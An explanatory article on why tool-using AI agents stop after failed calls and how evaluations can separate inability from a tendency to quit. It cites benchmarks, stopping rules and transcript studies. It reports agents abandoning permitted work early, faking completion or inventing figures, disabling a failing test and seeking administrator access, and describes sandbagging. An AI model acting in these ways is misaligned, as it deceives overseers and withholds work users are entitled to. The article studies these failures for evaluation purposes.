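# When AI agents give up after failed tool calls: lack of ability or a tendency to stop, and how evaluations can tell

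## How a tool-using agent comes to stop

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a database query, shell command, web search or file editor, then reading the results and choosing its next step. Companies use agents to fix code, look up records and run analyses, and researchers evaluate them by setting tasks and checking the outcome. Many runs fail. Sometimes the agent has run out of useful things to try, and sometimes it stops after two or three failed calls, or before calling any tool. A benchmark usually scores both kinds of failure as zero, although the first suggests that the agent lacks an ability and the second may reflect only a tendency to stop.

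Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for the company's total sales in March. The agent has one tool that queries the sales database and another that reads files in a shared folder, which contains an export of the same figures. The agent queries the database, but the call fails, as do two retries. What the agent does next depends on the model, the cause of the failures, and the software that connects the model to its tools.

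### The agent loop

In a tool-using agent, a program around the model, called the harness, runs the tools for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a short structured text giving the tool's name and arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which again replies with a message or a tool call. In the sales task, the model requests a query, the harness runs it and adds the error text to the conversation, and the model then has to produce another reply based on a conversation that includes the error.

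In Codex this repeats until the model writes a message instead of a call. The message may answer the request or ask the user a question, and either one ends the loop and returns control to the user. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the same rule for the company's software kit for building agents on its model Claude, where the first response without a tool call ends the loop. Giving up therefore takes no special action. "Sorry, I could not reach the database" has the same form as "March sales were $412,000", and the harness handles both the same way. Anthropic's kit labels each finished run, with separate labels for hitting the turn limit, hitting the spending limit and being interrupted by an error. A run that finishes normally is labeled "success", and by these rules that would include a run that ends with an apology after three failed queries.

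Other harnesses require the agent to signal that it has finished. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a standard agent that must call a submit tool to finish. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the harness sends a message telling it to continue using its best judgement, or to submit if it thinks the task is complete. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that models sometimes stop calling tools by accident, for instance by writing that they are about to make a call and then not making it. An agent that replies "I will now retry the query" with no call attached would get another turn in Inspect, but its run would end in a harness that stops at any reply without a tool call.

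Benchmark designers have to pick one of these rules. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 127 tasks on services such as Notion and GitHub, uses the minimal loop, which ends at the first reply without a tool call, to avoid favouring particular models. That seems reasonable for most purposes, but it is less neutral for studying stopping, because a model prone to omitting tool calls by accident will appear to quit more often.

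### What a failed call looks like

A model receives the result of a failed call as more text in the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes how the harness returns the error message as the tool's result and can add a flag marking it as an error. In the sample case, a weather service is unavailable, and Claude's sample reply apologizes and invites the user to try again later. Claude therefore stops after one failure, even though this kind of failure is often temporary. When a call has missing or invalid arguments, Anthropic says Claude instead retries two or three times with corrections before apologizing.

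Some errors never reach the model, and an agent that fails to correct one of these has not given up. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, a server can report a malformed call either in the tool's result or as a protocol error. Model Context Protocol's *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* argues for reporting it in the tool's result, so that the model has the error in its context and can correct the call.

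*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) defines the "decision step" as the first request to the model that contains a failed result. At that step the model can repeat the call, change its arguments, call a different tool or answer in text. The right choice depends on the error, and the paper sorts errors into four kinds. The table applies this scheme to the sales task.

| Kind of error | In the sales task | Right response |
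|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Another process has locked the database | Repeat the same call, if repeating it is safe |
| Correctable | The query uses the column "amount"; the error text gives the valid name, "net_amount" | Call again with the corrected value |
| Permanent | The agent's account has no permission to read the sales data | Stop calling and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | The database has no table called "sales" | Depends on context: look for another table, try another tool, or report |

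The condition on repeating a call matters for tools that change something. Reading a sales total twice does no harm, but Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout does not prove that the operation failed, so an agent that repeats a payment after a timeout may pay twice.

How long the agent in the example should keep trying depends more on the type of error than on the number of failures. In RetryRealistic, a test environment from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a locked database, a timeout or a network error clears on half of all retries, while "permission denied" and "not found" never clear. If the retries are independent, both of the agent's retries on a locked database will fail one time in four, and the next attempt will still have an even chance of working, so stopping after three failures is premature. With "permission denied", the second and third calls were already wasted.

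The first error also doesn't always show which kind it is. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ImpasseBench by adding obstacles to otherwise solvable coding tasks. For each lasting obstacle, they specified what an agent must have observed before stopping is justified. When a software package is missing, the agent must have seen the import error and also tried and failed to install or download the package. In the sales task, checking the account's permissions once could be more informative than making three identical queries.

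A tool can also fail permanently without making the task impossible. If the database is down for the week, the agent can still get the March figures from the export in the shared folder. (If the manager's company has deliberately barred the agent from sales data, the agent should report that rather than get the figures another way.) *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of retail tasks, replaces some of the tools an agent needs with broken or misleading ones, but always leaves at least one working route to the answer.

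Some of their broken tools raise no error. For example, a tool that should return the status of a refund returns "tuna". *When Tools Fail* (2026), which presents a benchmark called ToolMaze, also varies whether failures are explicit or implicit, and whether they are temporary or permanent. An implicit failure in the sales task might be a query that runs without an error but returns last year's total. The agent has no error message to react to, so it may finish at once and confidently report the wrong number.

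### Persistence and adaptive recovery

Persistence means continuing to work after failures, whether or not the approach changes. Adaptive recovery means responding to a failure with an action that fits its cause. An agent that sends the same query fifty times to a table it has no permission to read is very persistent but not adaptive. An agent that reads the permission error once and then calculates the total it needs from an export in a shared folder has recovered adaptively after a single failure, with little need for persistence.

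*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that after a failed call or an empty result, models such as Gemini-3-Flash often issued the same call again with identical arguments. Rewording the call is not necessarily better. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) counts as a retry any superficial variant that keeps the assumption behind the failed attempt. By that definition, an agent that rewrites its SQL five ways to query a table it does not have permission to read has retried five times.

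*SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, splits recovery into four measures. "Adaptation" is the probability that the next action differs from the one that just failed, $P(a_{t+1} \neq a_t \mid y_t = \text{fail})$, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $y_t$ its outcome. "Tuning" is how often a changed call to the same tool succeeds, and "switching" is how often a move to a different tool succeeds. "Loop escape" is one minus the probability that the agent repeats the failed action exactly and fails again. Separate measures are useful because an agent that keeps changing its calls can score high on adaptation even if every call fails. But when an error is temporary, such as a locked database, repeating the call exactly is the right move and still lowers the adaptation score, so measuring recovery well requires knowing what caused the error.

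Agents can also show over-persistence, which is continuing after the evidence shows that they cannot make further progress alone. Chen and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder it could not write to. Within five steps, the evidence showed that only someone with higher privileges could help. The agent kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and stopped only when its budget ran out. A budget is the most steps, tokens or time a run may use, and in this run it was 80 steps.

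### The ways a run can end

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) ended a run when the agent succeeded, returned an answer, deemed the task complete (even if it had done nothing), got stuck in a loop, or gave up. Later work needs finer distinctions. Apart from success, the sales task could end in the following ways.

| Ending | In the sales task | What ends the run |
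|---|---|---|
| Pre-task termination: no substantive attempt | The agent replies that it cannot access company data, without having queried anything | The agent's reply |
| Early abandonment: some failures, but a workable path and budget remain | After the third "database locked" error the agent apologizes, with the export unread | The agent's reply |
| False claim of completion | The agent reports a March total that it made up | The agent's reply |
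| Justified stop with a report | The agent has no permission and no other permitted route; it tells the manager what access it needs | The agent's reply |
| Exhaustion of the budget | The agent repeats the query until it has no steps left | The harness |
| Stop imposed by the harness, or a crash | A cap on output length cuts off the model's first reply, or the machine running the tools fails | The harness or the fault |

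A grader that compares the agent's final figure with the true total gives every row zero, including the justified stop. Some benchmarks grade stopping itself. In ToolMaze, when a task has an explicit permanent error, the agent passes if it recognizes the failure and stops, and fails if it keeps calling tools. Woo and colleagues note that a pass on such a task means the model stopped, not that it completed the task.

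Real runs can be hard to assign to a single row. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max, given a research task, wrote a hypothesis, then said it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. The run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds, produced no experiment code and scored 0.0. The paper classes this as giving up, and it closely resembles pre-task termination. But the model's closing words are also consistent with it expecting a person to reply and tell it to continue.

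A run can be cut off before the model makes any tool calls, which can look like a refusal to try. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), 849 failed runs contained no tool call, and the harness had cut off 838 of them at the cap on completion length.

False claims of completion hide the fact that an agent stopped early. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of long coding projects, finds that failing agents often stop before their time runs out and report the work as complete. In a smaller test by Woo and colleagues, a data service refused a coding agent access, but in some runs the agent still wrote a results file, whose contents it must have invented. The agent with the locked database could likewise invent a figure and report it confidently, and its last message would not show that it had given up on the query.

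It is easy to tell when an agent has exhausted its budget, because the harness records it. Evaluators set limits because agents get stuck. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes caps on time, messages, turns, tokens and cost, and notes that runs that reach a cap are still scored, nearly always as "incorrect". The page describes the model as being "forced to give up", which conflates an agent quitting with the harness interrupting it. Even a clear record of how a run ended does not show why it failed. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several devices, divides failed runs into those that used up their budget and those in which the agent declared the task complete but failed the check. It adds that this division does not show where a run first went wrong.

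Terms vary between papers as well. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) uses "early abandonment" for runs in which the agent stops early or returns an invalid answer, whether or not a workable path remained. Wu and colleagues separate "abandoned" runs, in which the model decides that the task is infeasible, from a "premature stop", in which it halts without finishing or making the necessary calls. Applying the narrower definition in the table requires knowing that continuing would have worked, which a transcript may not show.

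A score of zero for the March total leaves out that fact. The agent may have been unable to write a working query or make sense of the export, which would be a limit of its capability, meaning what it would reliably achieve if it tried under suitable conditions. Or it may have been one step from the answer and stopped because it tends to stop after three errors, which would be a matter of disposition. A developer who wants to fix the agent, or a regulator who wants to know what it could do if it kept going, needs evidence that can distinguish the two.

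## What it means to say an agent could not, or would not, go on

To tell whether an agent could not go on or just did not, evaluators need a definition of "able" that does not depend on the score alone. Cognitive scientists have used a similar distinction, between competence and performance, since Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the usual definitions. Competence is the knowledge inside a system that underlies a capacity, and performance is what an observer sees when the system exercises it. For example, a tired speaker who stumbles over a sentence still knows the grammar. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies the distinction to machine learning, where an odd failure may reflect a deep gap in capacity or something superficial.

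### Ability as success when trying

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) turn this into a definition that evaluators can apply. They say a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes when he is distracted or the light is poor. Mistakes in a dark room do not count against his ability. For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the way the software samples the output, so a model that fails under one prompt may still have the ability.

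The condition about trying excludes accidents. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding the numbers. Likewise, if an agent invents a total for March and happens to get it right, that is no evidence that it can query a database.

This definition covers general abilities, such as being able to hit a home run, rather than the ability to hit one on the next pitch. Asking whether an agent could have gone on is usually more like asking about the next pitch. The question is whether more work would have produced the total, given the locked database, the export and the remaining budget. An agent that is generally good at reading sales exports may have no way forward in a particular run, and a single lucky recovery does not establish a general ability.

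The answer can also differ between the model and the agent built from it. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters and treat the surrounding software as background conditions, though they would count software as part of the system where every evaluation holds it fixed. They consider a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model behind the filter keeps its general ability, but the deployed system lacks it. Similarly, a model might be able to get the March total even though an agent built from it cannot, because the harness ends every run after three calls. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the "operational context" in its description of an evaluation, such as the tools, the settings and the limits on tokens or queries.

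A disposition is what an agent tends to do in given circumstances. Many papers call this a propensity, including *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. A disposition to stop is the probability that an agent stops in a given situation. For example, an agent might end 80% of its runs after three "database locked" errors but only 10% after three errors from a file reader. A single persistence score for a model averages over such situations, so it depends on the mix of faults in the benchmark.

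### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a thin sense that requires no will or intention. A model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They suggest a behavioural test in which the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 will give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

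If the sales task asked about April instead of March, the dates in the agent's query should change, and if they do, the three failed queries count as attempts. The closing apology, "Sorry, I could not reach the database", would probably stay the same, which suggests that the agent was no longer trying to find a total when it wrote that message. So the agent tried for three calls and then stopped trying. The test was designed for single outputs and does not settle how to classify the whole run.

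Whether an abandoned run counts as an attempt affects the result, because Harding and Sharadin's evaluation protocol discards outputs that are not attempts and judges ability on the rest. If evaluators count it, every early stop lowers the measured ability, even when the agent was one tool call away from the answer. If they discard it, an agent that quits whenever a task gets hard will look more able than it is. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about ability where a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and this warning applies to an agent that abandons most of the hard tasks. They also concede that behaviour may not be enough to determine what an output is directed at, in which case researchers may have to examine the model's internal computation.

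Another difficulty arises with systems that cannot try. Harding and Sharadin imagine safety training so effective that no prompt ever gets a model to attempt hate speech. "It would succeed if it tried" might still be true of that model, but it seems odd to call it able to produce hate speech. An agent that stopped after three errors under every prompt and in every harness would pose the same problem. One repair they discuss requires that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, measured by how likely the model is to produce that action. Availability then comes in degrees. An agent that retries in one run out of five merely tends to stop, but if it retries in one run out of a million, there is little difference between "would not" and "could not".

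### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

Most measurements of ability assume that more is better. The standard model from educational testing gives the probability of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. A tendency to persist does not fit this curve, because an agent can also persist too much. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a hill-shaped curve for tendencies of this kind. Each task demands a band of values, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and a system with tendency $\theta$ succeeds with probability

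$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

One S-curve lowers the probability of success when there is too little of the tendency, and the other lowers it when there is too much. The number $a$ sets how steep the sides are. They adjust $a$ and the scaling factor $A$ so that the probability of success is 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at each edge. With this adjustment, a band from −1 to 1 and a starting slope of 1 give a 57% probability of success at either edge, 7% at a tendency of 2, and under 1% at 3.

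They illustrate this with risk aversion. A system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both fail, although both may be able to calculate the expected values.

Applied to persistence, the curve would give different tasks different bands. A locked database demands an agent that will sit through several failures, while "permission denied" demands one that stops querying almost at once. If the two bands do not overlap, no fixed level of persistence succeeds at both. An agent that does succeed at both must be reading the errors and adjusting, which is adaptive recovery, and a single value of $\theta$ cannot represent it. (Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that a system might need two parameters instead of one.)

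In this model, the choice of test can also hide over-persistence. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1 and the hill becomes the ordinary S-curve for ability. A benchmark in which every fault is recoverable and retries carry no penalty has no upper edge, so the agent that persists most looks the most capable.

The evidence for the model so far comes from question answering, not from agents. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push twelve language models to different levels of four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. The estimated tendency usually tracked the intended level closely. They also trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would get right, with and without ratings of the tendencies each question demands. They measured the probability that the classifier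 ranks a success above a failure. On six existing benchmarks, adding the ratings raised this probability by 0.019 when the classifier was tested on a benchmark it had not seen, and by almost nothing otherwise.

Persistence was not among the four. The later battery by Romero and colleagues covers 28 tendencies, including conscientiousness and need for achievement, but it has no separate scale for persistence and leaves agents to future work. The hill describes well why both too little and too much persistence fail, but these papers do not show that it predicts when agents stop.

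### When stopping is the right decision

In decision theory, an agent should continue while $pV > c$, where $p$ is the chance that continuing succeeds, $V$ is the value of success and $c$ is the cost of continuing. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) applies this idea to individual tool calls, and finds that four of the seven models it evaluates make redundant calls and perform worse. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) derives a similar rule for agents that acquire tools one at a time. Costs already incurred don't affect the comparison, since they are the same whether the agent stops or goes on, so three failed queries matter only as evidence about $p$.

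Suppose there is a 20% probability that the sales database is permanently down. If it is not down, each call still fails with probability 30%, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the database is down after $n$ failures in a row is

$$P(\text{down} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^n}.$$

The next call works only if the database is up and the call does not fail by chance, so its probability of working is 0.7 times the probability that the database is up.

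| Failures so far | Probability that the database is down | Probability that the next call works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 45% | 38% |
| 2 | 74% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | 7% |
| 4 | 97% | 2% |

Whether the agent should stop after three failures depends on the cost of a call. Suppose the March total is worth 100 units. If a call costs 10, a fourth isn't worth making, because its expected value is only about 7. If a call costs 1, the agent should make a fourth call and, if that fails, a fifth, and stop only if the fifth fails too. The same transcript, with three errors and an apology, would therefore show a correct decision if a call costs 10 and early abandonment if it costs 1.

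These figures concern only the database. The $p$ that matters for ending the run is the chance of getting the total by any permitted means, including the export in the shared folder. *Scores Are Not Decisions* makes the related point that when a task needs several tools, the value of acquiring the next one depends on its chance of completing the required set, which may be small even if the tool is clearly relevant. For example, if the manager wants the total in euros, the export helps only if the agent can also find the exchange rate.

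An agent that looks only one step ahead can also stop too soon. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), which studies when a model should hand its work to a stronger one, points out that a one-step rule ignores the value of what the next step might reveal. In the earlier case where a call costs 10 and the agent has seen three failures, another query is not worth making. But a status check that costs 2 and shows for certain whether the database is down would be worth making, although it cannot produce the sales total by itself. There is about a 10% chance that the database is up, and in that case one more query has an expected net value of 60, so the check is worth nearly 6.

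Stopping may also be useful if someone else can take over. In Shaikh's model, the agent compares the cost of finishing alone with the cost of handing over. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, the helper is right 90% of the time, handing over costs 10, and the agent's remaining steps would cost 5. Handing over has an expected cost of 20, half from the fee and half from the helper's errors. Finishing alone costs 5 plus 100 times the agent's chance of being wrong. An agent that puts its chance of success at 80% should hand over, since finishing alone would have an expected cost of 25. Stopping early can therefore be right even when the agent would probably succeed, provided that stopping passes the task to someone who can complete it.

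Shaikh says the mathematics of stopping is classical and goes back to Abraham Wald's work on sequential testing. The newer result is a bound on how much worse an agent does when its estimate of success is poor. He therefore argues that improving the estimate matters more than refining the stopping rule. Confident errors in the estimate are the main danger, because they can make an agent stop at the wrong time even if it follows the rule perfectly.

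### How the same stop can have different causes

To follow the rule, an agent has to read the error, estimate its chance of success, weigh that against the effort required, and act on the result. A mistake at any step can lead it to give up with the same apology, and some of these mistakes come from limits of ability.

An agent may misread the error "database is locked" as meaning that it has no permission, and reasonably stop querying as a result. The agent lacks the ability to interpret the error, but the benchmark was supposed to measure a different ability, which is querying and adding up sales data.

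Or the agent may understand the error but misjudge the odds that the database is down. Suppose it assumes that a working database fails on only 5% of calls, when the true figure is 30%. After two failures it will be 99% sure that the database is down, when it should be 74% sure. If each call costs 10, it will skip a third query that was worth making. The agent is willing to work and weighs costs correctly, but it quits because it underestimates how often a working database fails.

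Language models estimate their chances of success badly, but the measured errors are mostly overestimates. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a case in which Gemini predicted success in 77% of its runs and succeeded in 22%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), all the models were overconfident before starting command-line tasks, by 13 to 41 percentage points for those it quotes figures for. Overconfidence should make an agent continue too long, so it is a poor general explanation for giving up early. However, these estimates are for whole tasks, and an agent that is too optimistic about a task may still be too pessimistic about a tool that has just failed twice.

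Differences in how agents weigh costs are closer to pure disposition. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. As failures accumulated, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the contracts, although its predicted success rate fell only slightly. Barkan and colleagues read this as strong risk aversion. Such a model may decline work that another model would accept at the same estimated odds.

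Finally, an agent may reach the right judgement and not act on it. It might write that the shared folder probably contains the March figures and then apologize without opening the folder. Experiments test for this gap by comparing agents' stated judgements with their actions. Disposition seems the better description if a small change to the prompt closes the gap, but if nothing does, it starts to look like an inability on Harding and Sharadin's account.

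Strategic underperformance, often called sandbagging, is a separate disposition in which a model does worse than it could because it expects a good score to lead to consequences such as further training or tighter restrictions. A sandbagging agent's effort depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, while an agent with an ordinary tendency to quit should quit under similar conditions whether or not anyone is testing it. A sandbagging agent could imitate any of the causes above, for instance by sending a malformed query on purpose. Telling it to continue might produce only more deliberate failures, which an evaluator could mistake for a lack of ability.

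### How much of a lost score comes from stopping

Evaluators can estimate how much of the lost score comes from stopping without first settling why the agent stops. Let $g$ be the share of runs that the agent abandons, $s$ the success rate in the other runs, and $r$ the share of abandoned runs that the agent would solve if it continued. Abandoned runs score zero, so

$$\text{observed score} = (1-g)s, \qquad \text{score with continuation} = (1-g)s + gr.$$

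The difference, $gr$, is the score lost to stopping. Suppose an agent abandons 30 of 100 runs ($g = 0.3$) and solves 49 of the other 70 ($s = 0.7$), so the observed score is 49%. If the evaluator makes the agent continue those 30 runs and it solves 12 ($r = 0.4$), the score rises to 61%. Stopping therefore accounts for 12 of the 51 original failures. In another 21, the agent failed without giving up, and in the last 18 it gave up but still fails when made to continue.

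In some of those 18, the agent may lack the skill to use a path that exists. In others, there may be no path, in which case stopping was right.

Without running the continuations, the evaluator knows only that $r$ lies between 0 and 1, which puts the score with continuation anywhere from 49% to 79%. Assuming that $r$ equals $s$, the 70% success rate on tasks the agent sticks with, gives a score of 70%, the same as discarding the abandoned runs as non-attempts. This attributes 21 points to stopping instead of 12.

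The error arises because agents do not abandon runs at random. Suppose 48 of the 100 tasks are easy and 52 are hard, and the agent would solve every easy task and a quarter of the hard ones if it always kept going. It abandons 6 of the easy tasks and 24 of the hard ones. In the runs it continues, it solves all 42 easy tasks and 7 of the 28 hard ones, or 49 of 70. If it had continued the abandoned runs, it would have solved all 6 easy tasks and 6 of the 24 hard ones, or 12 of 30. Its ability on tasks of the same difficulty is the same in both groups, but $s$ is 0.7 and $r$ is 0.4 because most of the tasks it abandons are hard. The bias can also go the other way, since an agent that quits over brief network errors on easy tasks might have an $r$ higher than its $s$.

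The value of $r$ also depends on how the evaluator gets the agent to continue. A bare instruction to keep working might rescue 12 runs, while a message that mentions the shared folder might rescue 18 and raise the score to 67%. The extra 6 points come partly from the evaluator, who found the alternative route for the agent. Extra budget, repeated instructions to continue, and a fresh conversation can also change $r$. If the prompt includes the instruction to persist from the start, it may also change the 70 runs that the agent would not have abandoned, so the formula no longer isolates the effect of stopping.

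A second chance can help for reasons unrelated to giving up, so some of the 21 runs that failed without being abandoned might also succeed with more budget or another attempt. If the evaluator gives extra help only to the abandoned runs, the 12 successes reflect both not stopping and having more chances. Giving both groups the same extra budget would show how much of the gain is specific to the runs where the agent had quit. Even then, 30 runs is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for $r$ is about 25% to 58%, so with $g$ fixed at 0.3, the score lost to stopping could be about 7 to 17 points.

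## What transcripts show about agents that stop early

The share of runs that an agent abandons, $g$, should be the easier half of that calculation. Benchmarks usually keep transcripts, which record an agent's messages, tool calls and results, and evaluators can look through them for abandoned runs. Several research groups have sorted their failed runs by how they ended. They find that agents often stop with budget left, but they disagree about what counts as giving up and why agents do it.

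### How often agents stop with work left

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) gave 14 models the job of a patient advocate, who helps patients get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, the agent must contact simulated clinics, insurers and suppliers to get a patient a new walker. Each model attempted each of 47 cases three times, for 1,974 runs in total. An agent has 150 actions per run and ends the run by calling a finish tool. Software then checks the state of the simulation, so nobody has to judge whether the work is done.

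Of the 1,053 runs that missed at least one required outcome, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the finish tool before completing the work. Only 219 reached the action limit. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had performed at least one operation, meaning an action that changes the simulated world, such as placing an order. Among the incomplete runs that stayed under the limit, 330 had only information left to collect, 146 had only operations or forms left, and 358 had both.

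Many of these runs probably meet the definition of early abandonment, because a program had verified that every case was solvable at the start. However, some actions are irreversible and some cases have deadlines, so an agent may have made the case unsolvable before it stopped.

Models also differ a lot in how their runs end. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 46 actions per case on average, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, reached the limit in 54% of its runs.

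On phone tasks, running out of steps is more common. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, with a limit of 50 steps. One task asks the agent to find the bank charge for a restaurant order and compare it with the receipt. When the models received both screenshots and a text description of the screen, 422 runs failed, and 51% of those used all 50 steps. The paper labels another 26% "gave up" and the remaining 23% "premature stop".

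These labels come from a formula. A separate model judges which of the task's criteria the agent met, and the score is the fraction met. A failed run that ended before step 50 counts as a premature stop if it scored at least 0.67, and as giving up if it scored lower. By this rule, GPT-5.4 Mini gave up in 47% of its failed runs.

MCPMark (Wu et al.) separates runs that ended normally but failed the final check from runs that visibly broke down, with breakdowns including malformed calls, exhausted turn limits, and runs labeled "abandoned" or "premature stop." Runs that ended normally made up most failures for every model, and over 80% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The share was lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash (52%) and GPT-4.1 (66%), whose breakdowns were mainly abandonments and premature stops.

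### Which tasks agents openly give up on

The rate of giving up also depends on what the agent was doing when it went wrong. In *DataClawBench*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 492 questions about companies, industries and policies using about two million records, with missing values and inconsistent names left in. Experts had listed milestones for each question, the intermediate results that a correct solution should produce. For each failed run, Zhang and colleagues found the first milestone the agent missed and recorded how the run ended. They counted a run as a voluntary give-up only if the agent explicitly said that it could not find the evidence or that the information seemed unavailable.

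| First step the agent missed | Voluntary give-up | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up one fact about one entity | 45.7% | 37.2% |
| Ranking or selecting | 25.0% | 56.9% |
| Computing a statistic, such as a median | 22.2% | 56.8% |
| Looking up or counting policies | 16.9% | 66.0% |
| Comparing, or answering yes or no | 15.5% | 63.1% |
| Counting or summing over a group | 10.6% | 69.0% |

(The other runs in each row timed out, ended without a usable reply or fitted no category.)

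Zhang and colleagues suggest that a failed lookup clearly signals that something is missing, while a sum over incomplete data still produces a plausible number. In the sales task, an agent might apologize when a query returns no rows, but if the data lacks the last week of March, a query for the total would still return a number, and the agent might report it. This explanation seems plausible, but lookups and sums also differ in difficulty, and the table cannot separate the two effects. Either way, how often an agent openly gives up depends partly on the benchmark's mix of questions.

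### How labelling rules decide what counts as giving up

These rules can put the same run in different categories. The table below applies them to two versions of the sales task. In one, the agent gets three "database locked" errors and apologizes without reading the export. In the other, it invents a total.

| Labelling rule | Apologizes | Invents a total |
|---|---|---|
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Finished with work open | Finished with work open |
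| Jang and colleagues | Gave up | Gave up |
| Wu and colleagues | Abandoned | Ended normally, failed the check |
| Zhang and colleagues | Voluntary give-up | Wrong answer |

(The second row assumes that neither run meets two thirds of the task's criteria.)

Rules that use only step counts and final states cannot distinguish agents that gave up from agents that claimed to be done. In BABA-Bench, reviewers read the agents' closing summaries and found 717 clear claims of completion, 233 of them (32%) from runs that had missed a required outcome. Telling such an agent to keep trying may not help if it wrongly believes the task is finished.

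A run's label also depends on where the cut-offs are set. In one iOSWorld run, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped work on a game-day plan after 44 steps with a score of 0.65, which counts as giving up under the rule. Tasks have 8.4 criteria on average, so meeting one more would typically add about 0.12 and change the label to premature stop. The judge's scores also differed from human graders' scores by 0.10 on average, which is enough to change the label. If the limit had been 40 steps instead of 50, the same run would have counted as exhausting its budget.

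### Runs that end before any work

Pre-task termination was rare in BABA-Bench, but small models often stop this way in some harnesses. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four open models, with roughly 2 to 35 billion parameters, on 18 tasks that require the agent to produce files. They ran each model in their own harness, also called Mingbird, and in goose, opencode and agent-mini. In 21 of the 72 opencode runs, the model never called a tool. The smallest model had 54 runs in the three harnesses other than Mingbird. Of these, 53 ended within two minutes, although the agent had at least 90 minutes, and 31 scored zero.

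Wang and Huang conclude that the agents mostly did not attempt these tasks. The smallest model averaged 0.82 out of 1 in Mingbird, against 0.27 in the best of the other harnesses, so it could do much of the work in a suitable harness. But the harness may have caused some of the stops directly. Wang and Huang suspect that opencode counts a task as completed when it meets certain starting states it cannot resolve, though they did not examine its code. They also found that the software running agent-mini recorded eight lost connections to the model as completed runs.

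Mingbird checks the agent's files when the agent tries to finish, and blocks it from finishing if, for example, a required file is missing or a test fails. This happened at least once in 40 of its 72 runs, so the models often tried to stop too soon there as well. Only 4 of the 72 runs ended below half credit. On 18 new tasks with the smallest model, turning off five of the six checks lowered the average score from 0.86 to 0.71, a drop of 0.15 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25). This is better evidence than the comparison between harnesses, because the model, prompt and tools stayed the same.

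A single short run is harder to interpret. For the four-turn AutoResearch run described earlier, repeating the task in a harness that answers "continue" would help show whether qwen3.7-max had given up or was waiting for a reply.

### Why researchers think agents stop

Wu and colleagues attribute the abandoned and premature runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 to weaker reasoning and planning. They may be right, but these models also differ from the others in many other ways, including how readily they write a reply without a tool call, which ends a run in MCPMark. Changing how much a single model reasons would be a better test. Wu and colleagues did this for several models. GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 30% at high, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 28%. However, they report the effect on success, not on how often the models abandoned tasks.

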